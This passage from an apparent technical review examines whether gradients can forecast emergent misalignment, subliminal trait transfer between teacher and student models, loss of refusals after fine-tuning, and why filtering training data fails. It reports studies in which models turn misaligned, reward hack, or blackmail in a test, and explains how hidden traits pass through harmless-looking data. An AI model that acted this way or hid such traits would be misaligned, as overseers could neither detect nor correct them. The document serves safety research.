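Part of this disagreement may come from how researchers measure misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that measured rates of misalignment change with the questions, the judge and the thresholds. The researchers tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in 8 models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. A probe set of power-hungry answers and one of dangerous medical advice could therefore give different but correct forecasts for the same training run.

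### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A dataset of bad medical advice, like a dataset of only refusals, fits more than one rule. A model trained on it could learn the narrow rule of giving bad advice about medicine or the general rule of giving bad advice about everything. According to Reddy and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues argue that the general rule is easier to learn. It reaches a lower loss, is more stable, and has more influence on how the model predicts pretraining text.

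A model with two weights shows why gradient descent would favour a general change over a narrow one. Suppose the model is trained only on examples of bad medical advice. Raising the first weight makes bad advice more likely on every subject, and raising the second does so only for medicine. If the slopes of the training loss with respect to these weights are −3 and −1, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises them by 0.3 and 0.1. The loss falls by about 1.0, and 0.9 of that comes from the first weight, so the model has mostly learned to give bad advice on every subject.

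Wang and colleagues suggest what the general version might be. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. Of 2.1 million features, they tested the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. The one with the strongest effect on misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned.

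The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including bad ones. A malicious character is more likely to give harmful advice, so activating it lowers the training loss but also brings out its other behaviour. This would explain the educational control, since a teacher who supplies flawed code for a course isn't malicious. It also fits how easily the researchers reversed the effect. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, only 0.1% of answers were misaligned.

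Jeremiah Giordani proposes instead in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that training on insecure code undoes the model's earlier alignment training, so the model reverts to the behaviour it had after pretraining. Giordani tested an answer in which the model wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The pretrained and misaligned models gave this answer similar probabilities, and the aligned model gave it a much lower one.

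Wang and colleagues found evidence that losing safety training does not fully explain broad misalignment. They repeated the supervised experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. However, it had been trained to be a helpful assistant, and the bad advice could have weakened that training instead.

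### Removing the persona from activations and from gradients

If fine-tuning activates a persona that already exists, a researcher should be able to find it in the starting checkpoint and block it. Nadaf tried this with Qwen2.5 14B in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf ran the same answer through the model twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected only who was supposed to be speaking.

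Nadaf did this for four subjects and kept the four strongest directions for each. The subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. The model therefore represents a reckless speaker in a similar way whether the subject is code or sport. Nadaf then removed these directions or added them at different points.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Control |
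|---|---|---|
| Remove from activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% → 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Remove from activations after fine-tuning | 36% fewer | No reduction with a random subspace |
| Add to activations of the original model | 0.0% → up to 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector |
| Remove from weight gradients throughout fine-tuning | 26.7% → 26.6% | n/a |

The results for activations are good evidence that the persona contributes to misalignment. But removing the persona during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The model's score for giving bad advice in the training subject was 0, compared with 0.902 after ordinary fine-tuning. The intervention may therefore have blocked learning altogether instead of limiting it to the narrow task.

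Applying the same projection to the weight gradients had no effect on misalignment, and the model still learned most of the narrow task. The projection prevents the trained matrices from changing what they write directly into the persona subspace, but other weight changes can probably still activate the persona by altering the inputs to later layers, which can already produce it. The comparison with the activation experiments isn't exact, because Nadaf trained seven types of weight matrix in those and only two in the gradient experiments.

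This matters for forecasting because a direction that controls behaviour in the activations may be the wrong one to look for in the gradients. A probe set avoids this problem because the gradient of a harmful answer's loss includes every route, direct or indirect, by which a weight can affect that answer.

### Gradient overlap before and after training

Reddy and colleagues tested directly whether gradients link insecure code to the harmful answers that appear later. They used two models that had already become misaligned, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that Betley and colleagues trained and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model that another researcher had trained in the same way. They asked each model questions unrelated to code and used the answers that Claude judged clearly misaligned as the probe set.

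The researchers then used SimpleLoRIF to compute a gradient for each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples, and scored each example by its average similarity to the gradients of the harmful answers. An AUC above 0.5 means the insecure examples tended to score higher. The researchers also repeated the calculation with each model's weights from before it learned insecure code.

| Model | AUC at the starting checkpoint | AUC after training on insecure code |
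|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

In the misaligned Mistral model, gradients from insecure code were much closer to those from the harmful answers than gradients from secure code were. But a developer would need to make the forecast from the starting checkpoint, where this pattern was weak for Qwen and slightly reversed for Mistral. Anyone relying on the Mistral score would have judged secure code the more dangerous dataset.

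With 6,000 examples in each group, chance differences between examples would normally move the AUC by only about 0.005. So the starting scores probably reflect real differences between the two datasets, such as their style of code, but these differences didn't indicate which dataset would cause harm.

The high scores use weights that exist only after the model has trained on insecure code, so they can explain the change in the model only after it has happened. That training may have created the link that the scores appear to explain. It changed how strongly a step on one prompt affects another, which is the kernel K in Ren and Sutherland's decomposition. It also made insecure code more likely, which changed the push G. The score may partly reflect whether the model has seen an example before. Repeating the test on a model fine-tuned on secure code would help to check this.

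Even the starting scores are not strict forecasts, because they use harmful answers that came from the fine-tuned models. A developer could write such answers by hand, but would first have to guess that training on code might lead to them.

An AUC between two datasets also doesn't measure how much misalignment will follow. Suppose two insecure examples have overlaps of 0.12 and 0.11 with the harmful answers, and two secure examples have overlaps of 0.10 and 0.09. The AUC is 1, although both datasets push the model almost equally towards harm. If every overlap were 0.20 lower, the AUC would still be 1, but both datasets would make the harmful answers less likely. Forecasting the amount of misalignment would require the size and sign of the overlaps, the learning rate and the number of steps. Researchers would also have to test the forecasts on many datasets with different outcomes, and this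 experiment had 12,000 examples but only two datasets.

In Qwen2.5 Coder models that had not trained on insecure code, the AUC rose with model size from 0.507 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.549 at 3 billion, 0.573 at 7 billion and 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. The 14-billion-weight model's AUC was almost as high as that of the misaligned 32-billion-weight model. This comparison covers only gradients, so it doesn't show whether the models with a higher AUC would also become more misaligned.

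Reddy and colleagues also used one model's gradients with the other model's harmful answers.

| Model used for gradients | Source of harmful answers | AUC, starting checkpoint | AUC, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

The misaligned Mistral model separated the datasets nearly as well with Qwen's harmful answers as with its own. But when the misaligned Qwen model used Mistral's answers, secure code scored higher than insecure code about three times out of four. Both models were misaligned, so this reversal can't mean that secure code was the real cause. The score depends heavily on which model supplies the answers, even though gradients from one small model had been good enough to filter training data for several others.

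### Identical answers, different requests

Giordani compared gradients on the insecure and educational datasets, which have the same answers, at the starting checkpoint, before any training on insecure code. The gradients were for Qwen2.5 Coder 32B and covered only the output weights of its last attention layer. Giordani subtracted the average gradient, then computed the cosine between the gradients of every pair of examples. Examples from the same dataset often had similar gradients, while examples from different datasets often had cosines near zero or negative. Giordani concludes that the two datasets push the model in distinct and opposing directions.

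The result shows that the request affects the gradient, but subtracting the average can make the opposition look much stronger than it is. For example, if one dataset's gradient is (10, 1) and the other's is (10, −1), their cosine is 0.98, so training on either would move the weights in almost the same direction. Their average is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. This would happen whenever the average covers both datasets, and the sharp split in Giordani's results suggests that it does.

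Giordani's comparison also has no probe set of harmful answers, so it can show that the datasets differ but not which one will make a model misaligned.

Nadaf used a probe set of questions unrelated to code. Nadaf defined a margin as the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, and calculated how Adam's first step on insecure code and on educational code would change it. The step on insecure code favoured misalignment more in 69% of the 75 groups of questions. The difference was real but small, about 7% of the effect that the two datasets had in common. Their effects across the groups had a correlation of 0.99, so their gradients acted on the probe questions in almost the same way.

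Ranking other kinds of data by the same measure gives the wrong answer.

| Training data | Cosine between first step and misalignment margin |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the link between request and answer destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

A developer who picked the dataset with the lowest cosine would have chosen insecure code over ordinary conversation. Comparing the cosines with those of random vectors would not have revealed the mistake, because all the real text had cosines thousands of times larger than that of a random direction.

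Nadaf then trained the model on each dataset and compared the actual changes in the margin with those predicted by the first-step calculation. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.80 in runs of up to 375 steps, so the calculation gave a fairly accurate forecast from the starting checkpoint. But it mostly predicted which questions' margins would change under any training, including training on the educational data.

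The model's written answers didn't follow the small difference between the datasets either. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The gradients matched what Betley and colleagues had found in other models, but didn't predict how the model they were computed from would behave.

### A hidden effect that gradient theory predicts

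The theory does better on subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a model can pass on a preference through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a "teacher" model, instructed to love owls, writes sequences of numbers. Researchers filter out anything that refers to owls, then fine-tune a "student" on the numbers. The student is another copy of the same model without the instruction, yet it also comes to prefer owls. A student can acquire misaligned behaviour in the same way, so a developer could read every training example and find nothing wrong.

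Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains this for one training step. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate it and derive its main step. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, θ₀, and the teacher takes one small step on its own loss L_T. This changes its weights by

Δ = −ε ∇L_T(θ₀)

where ε is the teacher's learning rate. The student then trains to match the teacher's outputs on some other inputs. If J is the table of slopes of those outputs with respect to the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. With squared error as the student's loss and η as its learning rate, the student's first step is

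δ = η JᵀJΔ

To find the effect on the teacher's loss, take the inner product of its gradient with this step:

∇L_T(θ₀) · δ = −(η/ε) ‖JΔ‖² ≤ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so to first order the student's step never raises the teacher's loss. It lowers that loss unless JΔ is zero, which means the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the chosen outputs. This holds for any inputs, including numbers and random noise.

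Suppose the gradient of the teacher's loss is (2, 1) and both learning rates are 0.1, so the teacher's weights change by (−0.2, −0.1). The student is trained on one output, with slopes (1, −1), and the teacher's value for it is 0.1 lower than the student's. One step toward matching that value moves the student's weights by (−0.01, 0.01). The change in the second weight alone would raise the teacher's loss, but the two changes together lower that loss by 0.01 for the student.

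If the student starts with different weights, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose its slopes for the same output are (1, 1) and its gradient for the teacher's loss is (1, −3). Closing the same gap of 0.1 moves its weights by (−0.01, −0.01) and raises that loss by 0.02, though with other numbers the loss could fall.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion using Ren and Sutherland's decomposition. The influence passes through the kernel twice, first from the teacher's task to the outputs the student copies, then back to the task. When both models start with the same weights, the second passage mirrors the first, so the combined effect can't point away from the teacher's task.

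Unlike the other forecasts in this section, this one needs no probe set. If a teacher and student share a starting checkpoint, the theorem predicts that the student will move towards whatever the teacher learned, even if nobody tests for it. But the theorem doesn't predict how far the student will move, and it covers only one gradient step.

### From one step to a whole run

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the effect lasts. The teacher and student were small networks that started from the same random weights, each with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It never saw a digit during training, but it recognised 55%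 of digits on average, compared with 10% by guessing.

The overlap between the student's training gradient and the gradient for recognising digits was small but usually positive. The cosine between them averaged 0.0075 and was positive on 78% of steps. Two random vectors of this length would typically have a cosine of about 0.002.

To test whether this overlap caused the learning, the researchers reversed PCGrad: they removed the shared part of the two gradients whenever they overlapped positively. The student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. This is strong evidence that an overlap small enough to seem negligible, here a cosine of 0.0075, can have a large effect if it persists. Reducing the overlap only early in training did little to prevent the learning, and accuracy still reached 49%.

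Zhang and Chen tried to predict how much of a hidden behaviour would pass to the student. They trained networks to recognise both digits and clothes, then taught a copy of each to confuse trousers with sandals. This copy was the teacher. The student started from the original network and matched only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. From gradients, they estimated how much of the harmful change in the teacher's weights was visible through those outputs:

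χ = (g · Δ_visible) / (g · Δ)

Here g is the gradient for the confusion, Δ is the change in the teacher's weights from learning it, and Δ_visible is the part of that change that someone could reconstruct from the digit outputs.

| Network | Visible share, χ | Share of the confusion passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | About 0 | About 0 |
| Small ordinary network | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Simulated quantum network | 0.73 | 0.95 |

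The calculation needs only the starting network and the teachers, so a developer could run it before training the student. It ranked the types of network correctly but underestimated how much the student would learn. Zhang and Chen found that the student learned less once the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting point, because the first-order approximation no longer held.

### When teacher and student start from different models

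The theorem does not cover a student built on a different model from the teacher, and transfer to such a student was much weaker in most experiments. *Beyond Owls* (2026) studied a skill instead of a preference. A Qwen teacher learned to count letters, then answered general instructions. Training another copy of Qwen on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A Nemotron model trained on the same answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before training. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

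Preferences can pass from one model to another. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats as its favourite in 57% to 80% of answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separately tested the things that two models can have in common, using Pythia, a family of small open models that includes versions with different initial weights or a different order of pretraining data. They trained many student models on number sequences generated by teacher models that preferred a particular animal, then counted how many students preferred that animal more strongly than every student in a control group did.

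| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among these students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer occurred in every case, so a shared starting point isn't necessary. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the effect for one step under a condition that only the first row meets, but doesn't rule it out elsewhere. Two models that began pretraining with the same weights but saw the data in a different order don't meet the condition, because their weights differ by the time fine-tuning begins.

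Part of the weaker transfer may come from number frequencies alone. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched the original frequencies but had no other pattern. In the Pythia models, these still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model. A teacher's preference can therefore change how often it writes particular numbers, and a student can learn from those frequencies. In larger models from the OLMo family, the random numbers produced only 5% to 36% of the transfer.

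Researchers also disagree about which optimiser the effect needs. Blank and colleagues were able to pass on a preference with Adam but not with plain gradient descent. Tang and colleagues got plain gradient descent to work by using a much higher learning rate. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent but predicts only the direction of a small step, so a real effect could easily be too weak to notice at an ordinary learning rate. Using a different model to write the training data should reduce the risk of passing on a hidden trait, but it doesn't remove it.

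## Why overlap at the start can miss what training does later

A gradient describes how a loss changes near one set of weights. Training changes the weights, and the gradient changes with them. This may be why Reddy and colleagues found a strong link between insecure code and harmful answers in a misaligned Mistral model, but not in the same model before the training that misaligned it.

### The term that the forecast leaves out

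The first-order forecast is the start of a longer formula. If training changes the weights by δ, the change in B's loss is

L_B(θ + δ) − L_B(θ) ≈ g_B · δ + ½ δᵀH_B δ

where H_B is the curvature of B's loss. The forecast uses only g_B · δ, but the curvature term matters more as training goes on.

In the two-weight example, one training step on A changes the weights by −0.2 and −0.1, and the forecast is a 0.1 rise in B's loss. Suppose B's loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and none along the second. The curvature term is then ½ × 10 × 0.2² = 0.2, twice the first-order term, so B's loss rises by 0.3. Curvature can also make B's loss rise when the forecast is a fall. If B's gradient were (1, −1), with the same curvature, the forecast would be a fall of 0.1, but B's loss would rise by 0.1.

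Smaller steps don't solve the problem, because training takes more of them. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, training takes ten steps, and A's gradient stays the same throughout. The weights end up in the same place as before, so B's loss still rises by 0.3. Multiplying the first forecast by ten gives a rise of 0.1, while recomputing B's gradient before every step and adding up the ten forecasts gives 0.28.

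*GradShield* (2026), which scores how much each fine-tuning example would harm safety, includes a theorem about this error. After n steps with learning rate η, the error of the first-order score is of order nη² if the gradients are recomputed along the way. To save computation, the method takes gradients only from the starting model and uses a single safety example as its probe. The theorem doesn't cover this shortcut, whose error can grow to order (nη)², n times larger. In the ten-step example, the error is 0.02 with recomputed gradients and 0.2 with the shortcut.

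### Why the first-order forecast can be zero

A developer who wants a model to keep behaving as it does now might build the probe set from the model's own answers. On average, the first-order forecast will then be no change, whatever the training data. For a prompt x, the average gradient over the model's own answers is

Σ_y p(y | x) ∇log p(y | x) = Σ_y ∇p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The first equality holds because ∇log p equals ∇p divided by p. The sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so any increase in one answer's probability is offset by decreases in others.

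For example, suppose a model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a single weight sets the difference between their logits. The slopes of the two log-probabilities with respect to that weight are 0.2 and −0.8, so their probability-weighted average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Any overlap between a dataset and a probe set sampled from this model would be small and due only to sampling noise.

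Drift away from the model's current behaviour therefore starts at second order. For a small change δ in the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new models is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where F is the Fisher information, the average of ∇log p ∇log pᵀ over the model's own answers. In the example, F is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If training lowers the weight by 0.5, KL is about 0.02. Raising it by 0.5 gives about the same figure, so the sign of the movement, which is what gradient overlap is good at predicting, makes almost no difference to the total drift.

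Although the gradients average to zero, they still contain information about particular answers. Lowering the weight by 0.5 raises the rarer answer's probability from 20% to 29%, and a first-order forecast for that answer alone is fairly accurate. A refusal margin, which compares two chosen answers, also avoids the cancellation. Its slope here is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and it would still be 1 if the model gave the first answer 99% of the time.

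By contrast, a probe set that contains only the wanted answer has almost no gradient when the model gives that answer 99% probability. The Fisher information is also only 0.0099. If training moved the weight far enough to lower the probability to 50%, the KL divergence would be 0.64, but the second-order formula would give 0.10. Adding curvature at the starting checkpoint therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast of a large change.

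### A theory of delayed damage

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* bases its theory of lost refusals on this second-order drift. Training on harmless data often weakens refusals, which is puzzling if safety depends on only a few directions in the weights, because training on an unrelated task should then hardly affect them. With 100 sensitive directions in a model with 3 billion weights, a random step would have only about a thirty-millionth of its squared length in those directions.

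The theory's answer is that training can begin at right angles to the sensitive directions and then bend towards them. It needs three conditions:

- Nearly all the Fisher information for the safety skill lies in a few directions.
- The fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions at the start.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the gradient towards them as the weights move.

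Let g be the fine-tuning gradient at the start, H the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, and t the training time, which is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Early in training, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ₀ ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

The term −t g has almost no component along the sensitive directions, so movement along them comes mainly from ½ t² H g and grows as t². The damage is half the Fisher information times the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴.

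Suppose a model has two weights. Refusals don't depend on the first, and the second has a Fisher information of 100. The fine-tuning gradient starts at (2, 0), so only the first weight moves at first, but each unit it moves changes the slope along the second by 1. At time t, the first weight has moved by about −2t and the second by about t². When t is 0.1, the second weight has moved by 0.01 and the damage is ½ × 100 × 0.01² = 0.005. When t is 0.2, it has moved by 0.04 and the damage is 0.08. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, which could look like a sudden collapse to someone who tests the model only occasionally.

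The mathematics depends on the strong assumptions that training follows the gradient smoothly, without Adam or random batches, and that the starting model's answers match the ideal ones exactly. The paper shows that the second assumption can be replaced by a weaker one, that the damage is at least as large as the Fisher formula gives, apart from a cubic error. The sensitive directions may also rotate during training, and the result then holds only if the bending is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

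The published proof also has a gap. Its lower bound on the damage is a term in t⁴ minus an error that may be as large as t³. Early in training t is small, so t³ is larger than t⁴ (at t = 0.1, they are 0.001 and 0.0001). The bound can therefore be negative, in which case it doesn't guarantee any damage. A more careful argument might repair this, but for now the fourth-power law is a plausible but unproven approximation.

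The researchers also did not check whether damage to a real model grows with the fourth power of time, or measure how strongly the gradient bends. They tested only the condition about Fisher information, using 100 safe answers, and found that a few directions did dominate. Guo and colleagues, who locate the failure in the late layers, also found that refusals depend on fewer directions than science questions do. But they found that safety training had made the most sensitive direction roughly a hundred times less sensitive in most layers, which fits poorly with a theory that attributes the damage to high sensitivity at the start.

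A developer can estimate the curvature term the theory needs, the product Hg, by comparing the gradient before and after a small trial step. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* describes the necessary curvature analysis as requiring too much computation, but that is true only of computing the whole matrix H. In the example, a trial step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the gradient from (2, 0) to (2, −0.02), which shows the bend towards the second weight. The estimate needs only the starting checkpoint and the data, so it could be part of a true forecast.

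### An overlap score that needs a trained model

The researchers did test a simpler measure. Their overlap score is

score = ΔWᵀ F ΔW

where ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, compressed by random projection, and F is the Fisher information for safe answers at the starting checkpoint. Apart from a factor of two, this is the second-order formula for KL.

They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how harmful the models' answers to 520 harmful requests were, on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings.

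| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
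| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The paper states that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but Llama's ratings didn't rise after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics.

With full fine-tuning, the overlap scores for bad financial and medical advice were similar to those for openly harmful answers, and the scores for ordinary data were much lower. The exception was Alpaca Top 100, the harmless-looking examples that He and colleagues had selected by gradient. Training on them made both models much more harmful, yet their scores didn't stand out clearly from those of ordinary data. The paper suggests that random projection added noise, or that Alpaca's variety made the result less clear.

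The score's one miss in seven was Alpaca Top 100, the only dataset whose danger was hard to see in the text. This miss matters more than its frequency might suggest, because a knowledgeable reader could recognise bad financial or medical advice without using gradients.

With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. The researchers suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which would make Fisher information from the starting model less relevant, or that curvature matters more when training can change the weights in fewer ways. They tested neither explanation. LoRA is the usual way to fine-tune large models, so this seriously limits the score's practical use.

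The paper presents the score as a way to assess risk before deployment using only the dataset and precomputed Fisher information. As tested, however, the score requires the weight change ΔW, which exists only after fine-tuning, when a developer could test the model directly. Replacing ΔW with the first training step would make the score a forecast, but the theory implies that this forecast would often fail, because the first step barely moves the weights in the sensitive directions.

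The score also grows with the square of the distance the weights move. Some datasets may have scored highly because they changed the model more, not in a more dangerous direction. Dividing each score by the squared length of ΔW would separate these explanations.

### Why the effects of examples don't add up

The first-order forecast for a mixture of datasets is the weighted average of the forecasts for its parts. Real training can break this rule. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some of their datasets had little effect alone but changed a model strongly when mixed with harmless examples.

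In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 8B only on 600 requests for the name of a bird, all from a user called Michael and answered with American names no longer in use. The model then adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to general questions that mentioned Michael. When they added 20,000 requests from users with other names, answered with bird names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9% for questions that mentioned Michael and stayed low for other names.

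Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the 600 examples, bird questions and the name Michael always occur together, so the language model could connect the old-fashioned style with either. It represents the task more strongly than a single name, so it connects the style with the task more easily. Ordinary conversation isn't about birds, so little of the style appears there. The added examples show bird questions without the old-fashioned style, which makes the name the better explanation for it.

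A simplified version with two weights shows why a first-order forecast misses the effect. The weight w₁ connects the old style with bird questions, and w₂ connects it with the name Michael. The amount of old style is 3w₁ + w₂ for the original examples, 3w₁ for the added ones, and w₂ for a general question that mentions Michael. The target is 1 for the original examples and 0 for the added ones, the loss is the squared error, and both weights start at zero.

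| Training data | Final w₁ | Final w₂ | Old style in a general question that mentions Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Original and added examples | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At the start, the model already gets the added examples exactly right, so their gradient is zero and the predicted effect of adding them is also zero. They affect training only after the original examples have raised w₁, because the model then has an error on the added examples and their gradient is no longer zero.

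Something similar should happen whenever the starting model writes the added answers itself, because their average gradient is close to zero. Clarke and colleagues ran such an experiment with number sequences. A teacher model instructed to speak German wrote 5,000 sequences for a user called Michael, and a student model trained on them never answered in German. Adding 100,000 sequences that the original model had written for other users made the student answer in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael. Training on the 5,000 sequences alone for as many steps still produced no German, so the extra steps weren't the cause.

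The full regression model includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It gives the share of the trait that the student connects with the name as

share = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here n_p is the number of original examples, n_c is the number of added ones, and q measures how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly the penalty discourages connecting the trait with the task and with the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the share is 0.03 for 600 original examples alone and 0.28 after adding 20,000 closely matching ones. Adding unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. In the bird experiment, general instruction data had no effect either.

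The regression model doesn't explain everything. Another language model, Gemma 3 4B, learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more of the teacher's sequences without any added data, although the formula gives a share close to zero. The optimiser also mattered. With plain gradient descent, the bird data produced the persona about as often with the name Michael as without it (8.8% and 10.1% of answers). The language-model experiments used only two small models and specially constructed data.

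In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B on examples of reward hacking, each with an instruction that asked for it. Developers use such instructions in the hope that the model will misbehave only when someone asks. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the trained model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When hacking examples made up only 20% of a dataset of the same size, and the rest were the model's own ordinary answers, the figure was 15.7%. A developer who tested training on the hacking examples alone would have underestimated the risk of mixing them with ordinary answers.

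Scoring each example separately can't reveal effects like these, and scoring every pair quickly becomes impractical because 10,000 examples form about 50 million pairs. Measuring the gradient of the planned mixture at the starting checkpoint wouldn't help either, but measuring it again after a short stretch of training might, because the added examples would have a gradient by then.

### Why removing examples may not remove a trait

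Filtering training examples also assumes that effects add up, so deleting the examples that teach a trait should weaken it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update from June 2026, reports that this filtering often works surprisingly badly.

The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it blackmailed people in a highly artificial test. These traits didn't persist when the answers came from Olmo's original training data, so they depended mostly on the answers, not the prompts. A third trait, expressing negative emotion when users repeatedly tell the model it is wrong, hardly depended on which model wrote the answers.

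The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. For date confusion, they picked out 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, 540 where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

To see how this can happen, take an invented score and suppose the trait appears whenever the total is above 0.5. Gemini's answers contribute 1 on both the selected and the remaining prompts, while Olmo's contribute −1 on the selected prompts and 0 on the remaining ones.

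| Selected prompts | Gemini's answers on the rest | Olmo's answers on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | 2, trait | 1, trait |
| Deleted | 1, trait | 0, no trait |
| Olmo's answers | 0, no trait | −1, no trait |

All six outcomes match the pattern the researchers found. The contributions in this example add up, so the failure of filtering doesn't prove that examples interact as they do in homeopathic learning. Filtering may fail just because the remaining data can produce the trait without the deleted examples, while replacement answers teach the opposite. But a sharp threshold fits blackmail better than date confusion, which changed smoothly when the researchers replaced a random share of the answers.

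Redundancy of this kind also undermines methods that find the cause of a behaviour by estimating the effect of removing a few examples. If many different subsets are each enough to produce the trait, removing any one of them changes nothing, and every example looks unimportant. Using Gemini's answers on just 89 of the 10,000 prompts was enough to increase blackmail. Gemini or Olmo had refused each of those 89 prompts.

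*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) describes similar results from other work, in which models passed on negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship even after researchers had filtered out the obvious examples. Google DeepMind lists several possible reasons, including that mild versions of a trait may escape the filter, or that the model may infer from the remaining answers what kind of assistant would have written them. The experiments don't show which reason is right.

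Leaving data out of training can create a trait. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained a model to predict lists of random numbers, then used first-order scores to find the numbers that pushed it away from naming a particular animal as its favourite. When they trained a new copy of the original model without learning from those numbers, its reported favourite changed. First-order scores worked here, but the researchers computed them on a model that had already trained on the data. The numbers that worked best also differed between models, and between seeds and data orders for the same training recipe.

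### From loss to behaviour

Predicting the loss perfectly would not be enough to predict behaviour. A model produces an answer by choosing tokens based on their probabilities, and a small change in those probabilities can have a large effect on the choice, or none. The table shows two possible effects of training on a model that can either refuse a harmless question or answer it.

| Chance of refusal | Fall in loss on the refusal | If the model always gives its most likely answer | If the model samples at random |
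|---|---|---|---|
| 49% → 51% | 0.04 | Changes from helping to refusing | Refuses 2 points more often |
| 1% → 30% | 3.40 | Still helps | Refuses 29 points more often |

The larger fall in loss is 85 times the smaller one, but only the smaller one changes the most likely answer. With random sampling, the larger fall matters much more. A developer therefore has to know which decoding method the model will use before predicting refusals from a forecast of loss.

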